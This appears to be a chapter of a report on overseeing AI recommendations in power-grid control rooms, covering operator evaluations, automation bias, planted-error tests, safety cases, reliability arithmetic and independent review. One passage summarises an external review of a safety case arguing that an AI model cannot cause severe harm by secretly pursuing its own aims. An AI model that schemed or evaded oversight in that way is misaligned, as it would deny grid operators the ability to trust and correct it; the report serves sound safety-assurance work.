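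Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine controllable substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Operators check the next day's security the evening before, so the designers allowed about an hour for the calculation. It has five steps:

1. The software uses the DC approximation to calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step of the next day, with the grid intact and after each contingency. No arrangement may have more than three couplers open.
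2. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits, favouring those that remain secure for the longest part of the day.
3. It links these arrangements into strategies, each a schedule of arrangements for the whole day.
4. It groups similar strategies and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in their strengths and in the substations they use.
5. It runs an AC contingency analysis on the selected strategies, using the commercial software that TenneT already uses in operations.

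The third step is a shortest-path problem. If *s*ₜ is the arrangement at time *t*, the software minimises

Σₜ Σₖ *w*ₖ *c*ₖ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

where each *c*ₖ is a cost and *w*ₖ is its weight. The five costs cover the loading of the intact grid, the loading after a contingency, how often the arrangement changes, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change requires. The software repeats the calculation with many random sets of weights, because a strategy that minimises loading may need far more switching than one that is nearly as good. It doesn't combine the results into a single ranking. Operators sort and filter the strategies themselves.

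This version relied on search and optimisation, and its designers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. Experience with it is therefore weak evidence about how operators would handle a neural network's errors.

Operators see a table on the main screen with the highest loading in each time step, before and after a contingency, along with the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning levels. The default strategy, with every coupler closed, appears beside the alternatives. Operators can open the detailed results for any hour and a drawing of each substation that shows which switches would move.

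In TenneT's first deployment, the software searched historical days offline to produce a fixed shortlist of strategies. Its developers planned to update the shortlist about once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the operators. Each day, the software ran only the AC analysis of the shortlist and displayed the results. The developers did not start with a new set of strategies every day because they worried about the computing time and about overloading operators, who would have to understand each unfamiliar strategy before using it.

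The shortlist let operators examine a strategy over several days without hurrying, so in the evening they only had to decide whether it suited the next day's forecast. However, the list may not include the best strategy for an unusual day, and voltage was not among the five criteria. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They caution that day-ahead data usually contains errors and recommend retesting strategies on live data.

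### What the evaluation tested

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed a task. Four completed everything without help, two asked questions about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

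Three of the eight then used the tool freely on broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. Two of these three had been among the best performers in the first round.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

In the recordings, operators followed almost the same 20 steps each time, from choosing the data to inspecting the switching actions. They sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches would move. Skipping it is sensible when the strategy is familiar, but an operator who does so can't notice if the drawing shows the wrong switch.

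These results show that operators could find and understand the tool's output. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no test included a poor suggestion from the AI, so we don't know whether operators would reject a bad strategy. They also note that a more stressful situation could produce different results. Even if they had planted one error and all eight operators had caught it, the true catch rate could have been as low as 69% at 95% confidence.

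### Ignoring advice and trusting it too much

An experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came closer to testing an operator's judgement. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated control room in which a neural network recommended actions to fix contingency violations. The participant solved six scenarios with the recommendations and the same six without them, never seeing a scenario twice on one day. Each trial took about ten minutes.

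The recommendations made no significant difference to the time taken or the number of actions. The participant largely disregarded them and relied on the operations manual and personal experience instead. One reason was that the tool identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name. The tool also tended to recommend actions that did not match normal operating procedures. Heart-rate measurements suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with the tool.

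The experiment had only one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, so we can conclude little from it about operators in general. But it does show why a company should not treat every rejection as a caught error. This participant might have rejected a dangerous recommendation for reasons that applied equally to the good ones.

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people act on an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

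In a flight-simulator experiment in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice and they had the skill and authority to reject it. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Neither the GridOptions evaluation nor the Pacific Northwest experiment measured how often grid operators accept wrong advice. Operators may do better than the pilots because they routinely test their own ideas with contingency studies. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators exploring solutions mostly by hand and checking them with a simulation tool. But if an AI supplies both the solution and the study results, operators have less reason to run a study themselves.

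### Practice and alarms

Operators who rarely solve congestion themselves may lose the ability to judge a recommended solution. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires to study how control-room work was changing, mainly among transmission operators. Operators had more to do because the grid had become less predictable, but they and other specialists expected automation to make the work more passive. Svensson concludes that operators will need recurrent training to stay able to run the system by hand when automation fails. These findings are based on people's experience and expectations, not on measurements of lost skill.

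Some researchers predict that more automation generally improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling its failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and considered the earlier evidence for it weak for complex work. A utility should therefore measure how well its own operators perform without the AI, for example by having them solve the same kinds of congestion by hand every few months and comparing the results from year to year.

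Extra alarms can also weaken an operator's review. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, but operators can just as easily miss a warning that arrives among dozens of others. An AI that warns of every slight overload makes this more likely. An AI that filters alarms can help, but operators then depend on it to keep the ones that matter.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 volunteers in a simulated chemical plant into four equal groups, including one with no alarm filtering, one with filtering and one with AI support. Grid operators would need a similar comparison to tell whether an AI tool's advice improves decisions or whether the benefit comes from removing unimportant alarms.

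Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another approach, proposed in earlier work, in which an AI assistant alerts operators when it has low confidence in its actions, early enough for them to take over. These alarms could direct operators' attention to the hardest cases, but they would miss errors the AI made with high confidence, such as a plan based on a wrong line status.

### The operator's final say

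In a 2024 white paper, NERC said that the operator should have the final input on decisions that involve AI, and advised companies to train operators to use the tools. But respondents to its survey split almost evenly over whether they would know when an AI tool had given a bad answer. The survey did not test anyone, so some who answered yes could be wrong. An operator who has the final say can still approve a bad answer if they don't recognise it as bad. NERC's operator certificate doesn't cover how to recognise bad answers from AI tools.

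Operators can learn facts that the model lacks, which is a strong argument for keeping them. A technician may phone to say that a switch is stiff, or a power plant's staff may warn that a generator is unlikely to start. The weather radar may show a storm that arrived after the last forecast. Koster observed operators using many kinds of information like this, and no calculation based only on the network model could replace it. The information helps only if it reaches the operator before the decision and the operator connects it with the AI's plan. A company can make both more likely by showing the latest maintenance notes beside each proposed switching action.

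The argument doesn't apply to events that end before anyone can react. The last stage of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal took 24 seconds, and protective relays must isolate a short circuit in a fraction of a second. Waiting for approval would make these events worse, so relays already act without it. People oversee the relays in advance by choosing their settings and testing the equipment.

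Some AI tools act without a person approving each step. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, uses an AI tool that decides how much reserve power the grid needs to correct an imbalance, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview. A company with such a tool can't claim that a person checks every action, so it has to rely on limits the AI cannot exceed, advance testing and an independent monitor that can stop the AI. Relays are only a partial precedent because their rules are much simpler to test.

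Some decisions fall between these cases and allow a few minutes, which may be enough time for an operator to reject a plan but not to find another. The company could approve several fallback actions beforehand, as TenneT did with its shortlist, and have software check them continuously against the current network. The operator would then choose among familiar actions, with the latest contingency results for each already on the screen.

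### Testing whether approval is a real check

The most direct test is to plant errors in a simulator and count how many the operators catch. Some of these errors should be ones that the physics check would pass, since that is where the operator could add protection. For example, the model could show a line in service while the switching log shows it out, or a plan could use a switch where a crew is working. The simulated control room has to include the information that reveals each error, because otherwise operators could catch it only by luck.

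The sessions should also include good plans that look unusual. An operator who rejects everything strange would catch many planted errors, but would also reject many of the good plans that make the AI useful. Recording how often operators catch planted errors and how often they reject good plans gives *d* and *f* in the earlier formula.

If operators catch all of 59 planted errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors like these under the test conditions. One operator would take a long time to face that many, but 30 operators could each face two in a year. The company would then know the group's average but very little about any one operator. It would also need to count different kinds of error separately, because operators who reliably notice an overload might still miss a wrong date.

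Tools for such tests already exist. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Its test software can simulate failures and cyberattacks, and its methods cover operators' trust and workload. The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, combines an operator display, a grid simulator, AI agents and an alarm function (AI4REALNET, 2026, slide presentation). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use AINETUS, so a utility could adapt it for tests with planted errors.

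Operators in a simulator know that something may be wrong, and probably look harder than they would after many uneventful shifts. Their catch rate is therefore probably higher than it would be in real operations. Mixing a few errors into long, routine training sessions would make the test more realistic than an exercise in which operators suspect every plan. Nobody should plant unsafe plans in the live system, where a missed error could reach the grid.

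Logs from real operations can show whether operators behave as they did in the simulator. For each recommendation, the company should record:

- how long the operator had, and how long the decision took
- which results and drawings the operator opened, and any separate study the operator ran
- whether the operator approved, changed or rejected the plan, and why
- any information from outside the AI that affected the decision
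- what a later study with corrected data showed about the plan

An approval rate of 99.9% could mean that the plans are excellent or that nobody is reading them. The second explanation is more likely if most approvals take four seconds and the operator never opens the contingency results. But a longer approval time doesn't prove that the operator reviewed the plan carefully, since they may have been on the phone about something else.

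For a small random sample of non-urgent decisions, the company can also ask operators to write down their own solution before they see the AI's. If an operator repeatedly replaces a safe solution with an unsafe one from the AI, that is direct evidence of automation bias. If an operator's own solutions get worse over several years, the company may also discover the loss of skill before the AI fails and the operator has to work without it.

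## Building the safety case for an AI recommendation

A contingency study, an operator's approval and a crew's voltage test each catch some errors and miss others. A safety case brings together the evidence about these checks. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

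### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "no AI plan reaches the generators without passing a contingency study". The evidence for this claim might be last year's log of plans and studies. The argument might be that the dispatch software accepts a plan only with a pass code from the study, and that the log shows no exceptions. A broad claim rests on narrower subclaims, each with its own evidence.

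A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is genuine. Suppose the dispatch software ignores the pass code for a minute after a restart. If it never restarted last year, the log is accurate, but an unchecked plan could still get through next year. The engineers have to fix the restart procedure and test it, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. Nearly all useful safety claims about grid AI are constrained, because they depend on which lines are in service.

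### Safety cases that grid companies have published

UK Power Networks' *SDRC 9.1.3-4 Preliminary Safety Case* (2018) covers a new circuit breaker that acts 20 times faster than a conventional one. The company wanted to connect more local generators to networks where the added generation could raise short-circuit current above the equipment's ratings. The case has four main claims, on safety requirements, design, installation and operation. An evidence table marks each document as complete, in draft or not yet produced. The test and trial reports did not exist yet.

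The argument depends on the breaker failing less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 operations without a failure, and a field trial is unlikely to include that many short circuits. The case therefore also relies on certification of the design. During the trial, conventional breakers stayed in place beside the new one and the possible fault current stayed within existing ratings, so a failure would have done little harm.

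The Australian state of Victoria requires safety cases for whole networks. Major electricity companies must submit a revised case every five years and report all proposed changes to it, even minor ones, according to Energy Safe Victoria's *Energy infrastructure safety case guidelines*. The regulator's earlier guide, *Electricity Safety Case (ESMS) Preparation and Submission for MECs* (2019), suggests sections on formal safety assessment, network operation, training and incident reporting.

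No grid operator appears to have published a safety case for an AI that proposes dispatch or outage plans. British officials have moved towards asking for this kind of evidence. Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025), recommends clear governance as AI becomes more autonomous. The second edition of Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) refers to the need for proportionate assurance and effective oversight as companies deploy more AI. Participants in a regulatory exercise summarised in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) said AI's benefits arrive only once companies have shown that they meet safety and security expectations.

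### A worked case for tomorrow's plan

Suppose a fictional grid operator uses an AI every morning to propose which outages should go ahead the next day and how much each generator should produce in each hour. The top claim could be:

"Under the stated conditions, neither a blackout nor a worker injury is more likely when the AI proposes the next day's plan than under the present process."

UK Power Networks made a similar comparison for part of its case, arguing that the new breaker was no more likely to explode or cause an electric shock than the existing ones. A comparison avoids the need to estimate the total risk of a blackout, but the company also has to measure its present process, including how often conventional plans fail the same physics check.

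The conditions of use might be:

- The AI plans only the company's own network, and only for the next day.
- Forecast demand and the combination of lines out of service fall within the range of the tests.
- Every plan passes an AC power flow and a full contingency study before approval.
- A conventional optimiser produces a fallback plan by the same deadline.
- The AI cannot change the network model, approve an outage or issue a switching order.
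- Crews isolate, test and ground equipment as they do now.

If a plan fails the check, or the day's conditions fall outside the tested range, staff use the fallback plan, which must pass the same check.

The company also has to list the hazards. A plan might not withstand a contingency, or might appear secure only because the network model is wrong. A line could be taken out of service while the dispatch assumes it is available. A crew might treat the plan as proof that a conductor is dead. The AI might miss its deadline, or a software update might introduce a new error. UK Power Networks held workshops to identify its hazards. A grid operator should invite relay technicians and field crews to similar workshops, because they may know about a wrong setting or a stiff switch that isn't in the planners' records.

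| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Forecasts, line statuses and outage entries are accurate enough | Comparisons with switching logs and neighbours' models; a daily count of differences between the planned and actual network | Every record compared comes from the same wrong outage report |
| Plan | The AI's plans usually pass the check, so staff rarely need the fallback | Replays of past days and live trials, scored separately for days with lines out | The next unusual day is unlike any test day |
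| Physics check | The check rejects plans that would break a modelled limit, before or after a listed contingency | Planted unsafe plans; comparison with a second solver; logs showing that the check ran | A relay or generator does not behave as modelled |
| Operator | Operators reject some unsafe plans that pass the check | Simulator tests with planted errors | Operators see only a display of the same faulty model |
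| Field execution | Nobody touches a conductor before the crew has isolated, tested and grounded it | Clearance records; unannounced site visits | A crew in a hurry skips the test and signs the record anyway |
| Change control | Staff review any change that could invalidate the evidence before it takes effect | Version records; a fixed set of test cases that staff rerun every night | The supplier changes the AI without telling the company |

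At least one comparison has to start from the equipment itself to answer the data defeater. Suppose line A is due back from repair tonight, and tomorrow's plan sends 900 megawatts over lines A, B and C. The plan passes every study, but the repair overruns and the secure limit stays at 400 megawatts. Today's measurements can't show whether A will be back tomorrow, so staff have to confirm the line's status with the repair crew before the plan takes effect and repeat the study if that status has changed.

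The subclaim about the AI's plans matters less for safety because the check should stop bad plans. If the subclaim is wrong, the main effect will be that staff need the fallback more often, although automatic correction can reduce the number of rejected plans.

Planting unsafe plans as a test can't resolve the doubt (or "defeater") raised about the physics check. To resolve it, technicians have to test the relays and generators that most affect the check's results.

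The safety case should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard until simulator tests show that operators catch errors the physics check misses. If the case fails without that safeguard, the company has to improve the data or the physics check. The field subclaim doesn't depend on the AI as long as supervisors never accept a plan in place of a voltage test.

Change control deserves as much attention as the AI's original tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a faulty security-software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. A grid company can reduce the risk of a faulty update by running a fixed copy of the AI that the supplier can't alter remotely. The nightly test cases would then be a second safeguard.

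### Relying on the AI or on the checks around it

A developer might propose dropping the contingency study because nearly all of the AI's past plans were secure. The safety case would then rest on the AI's accuracy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this approach "safe AI" and argue for "safe use of AI" instead. Engineers don't know exactly how a neural network produces its answers, so they should treat it as an untrusted component and check its output from outside. Conventional software can check some AI solutions. It can check a dispatch plan, for example, because solvers for the network equations already exist.

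The required reliability is another reason to use checks. Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with a system that answers correctly 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a guard needs more assurance than the AI component it guards, which makes it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guard.

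A safety case based on checks still depends partly on the AI, because a worse AI sends more unsafe plans to the check, and the check misses some of them. Some recommendations also have no suitable check. For example, a safety case for postponing a transformer's inspection has to depend on the accuracy of the AI's ranking, which random inspections can measure.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

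Five-minute dispatch produces 105,120 plans a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% are unsafe and that an independent check misses 1% of those. About 1,051 plans a year would then be unsafe, and about 10.5 of them would pass the check.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe plans come from wrong data that the check also uses, so the check passes all of them. If *N* is the number of plans, *p* the unsafe share, *s* the share of unsafe plans caused by shared data and *m* the check's miss rate for the rest, the number that pass is

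*Np* [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

This gives 52.5 plans from shared data and 10 others, or about 62.5 a year. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Situation | Unsafe plans that pass each year |
|---|---|
| No shared errors | 10.5 |
| 5% of unsafe plans come from shared data | 62.5 |
| Same, but the AI makes half as many errors of its own | 57.6 |
| Same, but the check misses 0.1% of the other unsafe plans instead of 1% | 53.6 |
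| Same, but a separate comparison of line statuses catches 80% of the shared errors | 20.5 |

At these rates, an operator would gain far more from checking line statuses than from buying a better AI or a more accurate solver. The real rates could be very different, so the operator needs to measure them before deciding where to spend money.

An insecure plan does harm only if the contingency it is vulnerable to occurs while the plan is in force. The 62.5 plans would be in force for about 5.2 hours a year. If each is vulnerable to the loss of one line that fails once every two years on average, and line failures are unrelated to when insecure plans are in force, such a failure would occur during an insecure plan about once in 3,400 years.

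That estimate is probably too optimistic. Hot weather can make a line more likely to fail and put the AI in unfamiliar conditions. If the line were 20 times as likely to fail during those 5.2 hours, the coincidence would occur about once in 170 years, and a large grid has many such lines. A plan that overloads a line immediately can do harm without a contingency. Outage plans also stay in force much longer than dispatch plans. One insecure outage that lasts a week exposes the grid for 168 hours, about 32 times the yearly total for the dispatch plans.

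### What a clean test record can support

If an AI produces an unsafe plan with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero unsafe plans in 30,000 independent, representative trials therefore support a rate below about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

A dispatch AI produces 30,000 plans in 104 days, but these are not independent trials. The plan for 9:05 is based on almost the same demand, weather and network as the plan for 9:00, so getting both right is little more evidence than getting one right. The days may also be unrepresentative. A trial from June to mid-September includes no winter peak, and perhaps no day with line A out for maintenance.

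Failures also tend to come in runs. If the AI can't handle the loss of line A, it may produce unsafe plans until the line returns. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which *x* is the chance that a trial fails and *λ* is the chance that another failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

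(1 − *x*) [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* / (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is unsafe, ten times the rate the company hopes to rule out. If trials were independent, 30,000 plans, or 104 days, without a failure would be practically impossible. But if *λ* is 0.99, failures come in runs averaging 100 plans, or about eight hours, and the chance of no failures in 104 days is 74%. The company would then need about 28 years without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation, because ignoring them can make the result extremely optimistic.

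More trials also won't reveal an unsafe plan if the company scores the plans with the same wrong data that the AI used.

Testing is better suited to more modest claims. About 300 clean trials on unrelated days support an unsafe rate below 1% for the AI. Catching all of 300 planted unsafe plans that resemble the AI's real errors supports a miss rate below 1% for the check. If the two fail independently, multiplying these rates gives a combined rate below 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000. However, the multiplication is invalid if the AI and the check share data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failures.

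### Gathering evidence in stages

A company can't collect all the evidence before it uses the AI, because some evidence comes only from use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses building confidence through limited use, and stresses that tests have to match real operating conditions. For the day-ahead planner, the stages could be as follows.

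| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The AI plans several hundred past days | Errors on days with storms, heavy demand or maintenance | Live data faults and the behaviour of staff |
| Shadow running | The AI plans each day, but nobody uses its plans | Late data, network changes and missed deadlines | Whether operators rely on it too much |
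| Limited use | Staff use its plans in one region, with extra margin | How operators and generators respond | Other regions and rare conditions |
| Normal use | Staff use its plans across the network | Problems that take years to appear | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

In a replay, the AI should receive the data that was available at the time, including any errors, and the company should score the AI's plans with the corrected data. If the company replayed August 14, 2003 with the line statuses corrected, it would remove the error that misled MISO. The test days also have to differ from the days used in training.

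Shadow running takes time because a day-ahead planner produces only 365 plans a year. Even if every day were independent, a year with no unsafe plans would support only the claim that fewer than about 0.8% of plans are unsafe. The company should make sure the shadow run covers a maintenance season and both summer and winter peaks. During limited use, it could cap the three-line transfer at 850 megawatts instead of 900 and accept only outages that crews can quickly reverse.

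The safety case should require staff to stop using the AI immediately if an unsafe plan gets through both the check and approval, if the check stops running, or if plans fail the check much more often than they did in shadow running. The company should find the cause before resuming use.

Other events call for a review before the change takes effect:

- a new version of the AI, or new training data
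- a new line or generator, a changed rating, or renamed equipment in the network model
- a change to the solver, the contingency list or the data sources
- a change in how much the AI may do without approval

The size of the review should match the change. Renaming a station may only require rerunning the fixed test cases. That rerun is still worthwhile, because Peng and Nair found that merely reordering the data changed a surrogate's plans. A new 500-kilovolt line could mean going back to replay and shadow running. Every planned outage also changes the network, and a company can't repeat the whole review each time, so it should test common combinations of outages beforehand and use the fallback for the others.

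Victoria's five-year interval would be far too long for an AI whose supplier updates it every month, but Victoria's rule that companies report even minor changes would suit such an AI well.

### Three frameworks for utilities

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, is developing a framework called *SAFERai.power* that could help with the evidence. It includes an AI System Risk File, which records a tool's purpose, data sources, limits, test results, monitoring and the events that trigger reassessment. The file separates the supplier's evidence about the product from the utility's evidence about local permissions, procedures and training. This is useful because a utility can install a well-tested product unsafely, for example by letting it write to the network model. EPRI plans to publish templates for safety and reliability cases in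 months 13 to 18 of the project, and the full toolkit in 2028.

Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito helps a utility decide whether it is ready to adopt an AI. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sets out five steps, from identifying a business need to choosing safeguards. It sorts uses into four levels of consequence and rates the technology's maturity. The web version, *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, calculates a risk score from 1 to 45 using nine categories of consequence, such as safety and continuity of service. It recommends stronger safeguards where the consequences are worse but has no mandatory checklist.

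A high score can indicate that a utility needs a strong safety case, but it doesn't show whether the utility's physics check relies on the same incorrect line status as the AI. EPRI's file would be a better place to record such dependencies, though the utility would still have to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

The third framework, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), proposes a fixed rule. It comes from a group of control-system suppliers and other specialists hosted by the International Society of Automation, but it is not the society's official position. The group would ban generative AI from acting autonomously in the most critical systems, where a person would have to make each decision. It would let machine learning act autonomously even in those systems, reasoning that engineers can test a deterministic system, one that gives the same output for the same input.

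The ban on autonomous generative AI is easy to understand and enforce. The permission for machine learning is harder to defend, because a deterministic surrogate can recommend the same overload every time. The briefing also says regulators should restrict AI that affects the work of balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, so it's unclear whether the group would allow a surrogate to dispatch generators.

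One of the briefing's fictional examples also weakens the case for this line. In it, an operator follows a machine-learning forecast and lets an electric-vehicle charging station draw more power, which overloads the local network. The proposed rule would have allowed this use because the system was not generative and a person made the decision. According to the briefing, software checks against live grid data could have prevented the failure.

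An assessment therefore needs to examine what the AI controls and what can stop it, not just what type of AI it is. The *AI route map* (2026) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, considers both a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Stewart and colleagues similarly suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and manual control, while customer energy reports can be more automated.

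### Confirmation bias and independent review

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. A long document with many test results can then hide a weak assumption, such as that the physics check is independent. This is a serious objection to safety cases, and better templates won't resolve it.

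Independent review is the usual response. Barrett and colleagues tested it on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each worked on the case about one day a week for three months. They started by trying to show that the system was unsafe and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original conclusion.

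The reviewers found that the case didn't define severe harm or explain how human oversight would work in practice. Its tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The review showed that the published argument was too weak for a high-stakes decision, though it did not establish that the model was dangerous.

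Barrett and colleagues conclude that external review is valuable, but they are partly judging their own work, and Bloomfield helped develop the review method they used. Their best practical advice is that reviewers should list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list. Reviewers who read the developer's list first may overlook the same risks the developer missed.

For the day-ahead planner, a reviewer could write a counter-case in which a repair overruns but the outage record still lists line A as back in service. The AI and the physics check both use that record, and the operator sees the same status on the screen and approves the plan. To rebut this counter-case, the company would have to show that another source would reveal the error in time.

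A safety case written by an outside firm still needs independent review. UK Power Networks hired a consultancy to write its case and also planned to send it to an industry panel for review. A grid company could ask a neighbouring operator or its reliability coordinator to review an AI case, since they would share the consequences of a blackout. The reviewer needs access to the raw logs and the authority to delay deployment. The DeepMind review took four person-months in total, which would be a modest effort for a dispatch system but too much for every small update, so the company should reserve full reviews for major changes.

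### Which checks must remain

The same reasoning applies to the individual decisions in the table. Evidence can justify checking less often in some cases, but a good record in one kind of check does not justify dropping another.

| Decision | Physics check | Field check | Evidence that could relax either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute dispatch | AC power flow and contingency study for every plan | No visit for each plan; periodic tests of generators, relays and meters | A proof covering all AC and post-contingency limits on the current network could replace some studies; good test results could lengthen the intervals between field tests |
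| Day-ahead dispatch | The same, repeated if the network or forecast changes | Confirmation that lines due back have returned | A study that already covers the new conditions could avoid a repeat |
| Approval of an outage | Contingency study with the planned dispatch and all other outages | None for approval, unless the study depends on a doubtful rating or setting | An earlier study of the same or worse conditions could avoid a repeat |
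| Switching order | Simulation of every step, including all possible sources of power | Confirmation of switch positions | Reliable cameras showing all three blades could replace some visits |
| Work on a conductor | Cannot show that the conductor is dead | Isolation, voltage test and grounding every time | None |
| Return of a line to service | Calculation of the new flows and the angle difference across the open breaker | Confirmation that workers are clear and all grounds are off | An earlier study of the same conditions could avoid a repeat; nothing relaxes the field check |
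| Postponement of an inspection | Contingency study to estimate the consequence of a failure | Random inspections of low-ranked equipment, and any test the rules require | Several years of random inspections with few misses could lengthen the interval, within legal limits |
| Earlier inspection | Contingency study only if the work needs an outage | The inspection itself | A history of false alarms could justify a less intrusive first inspection |
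| Automatic protection within seconds | Simulations in advance, repeated after network changes | Periodic tests of relays, sensors and breakers | Continuous monitoring that meets the standard could lengthen some test intervals |
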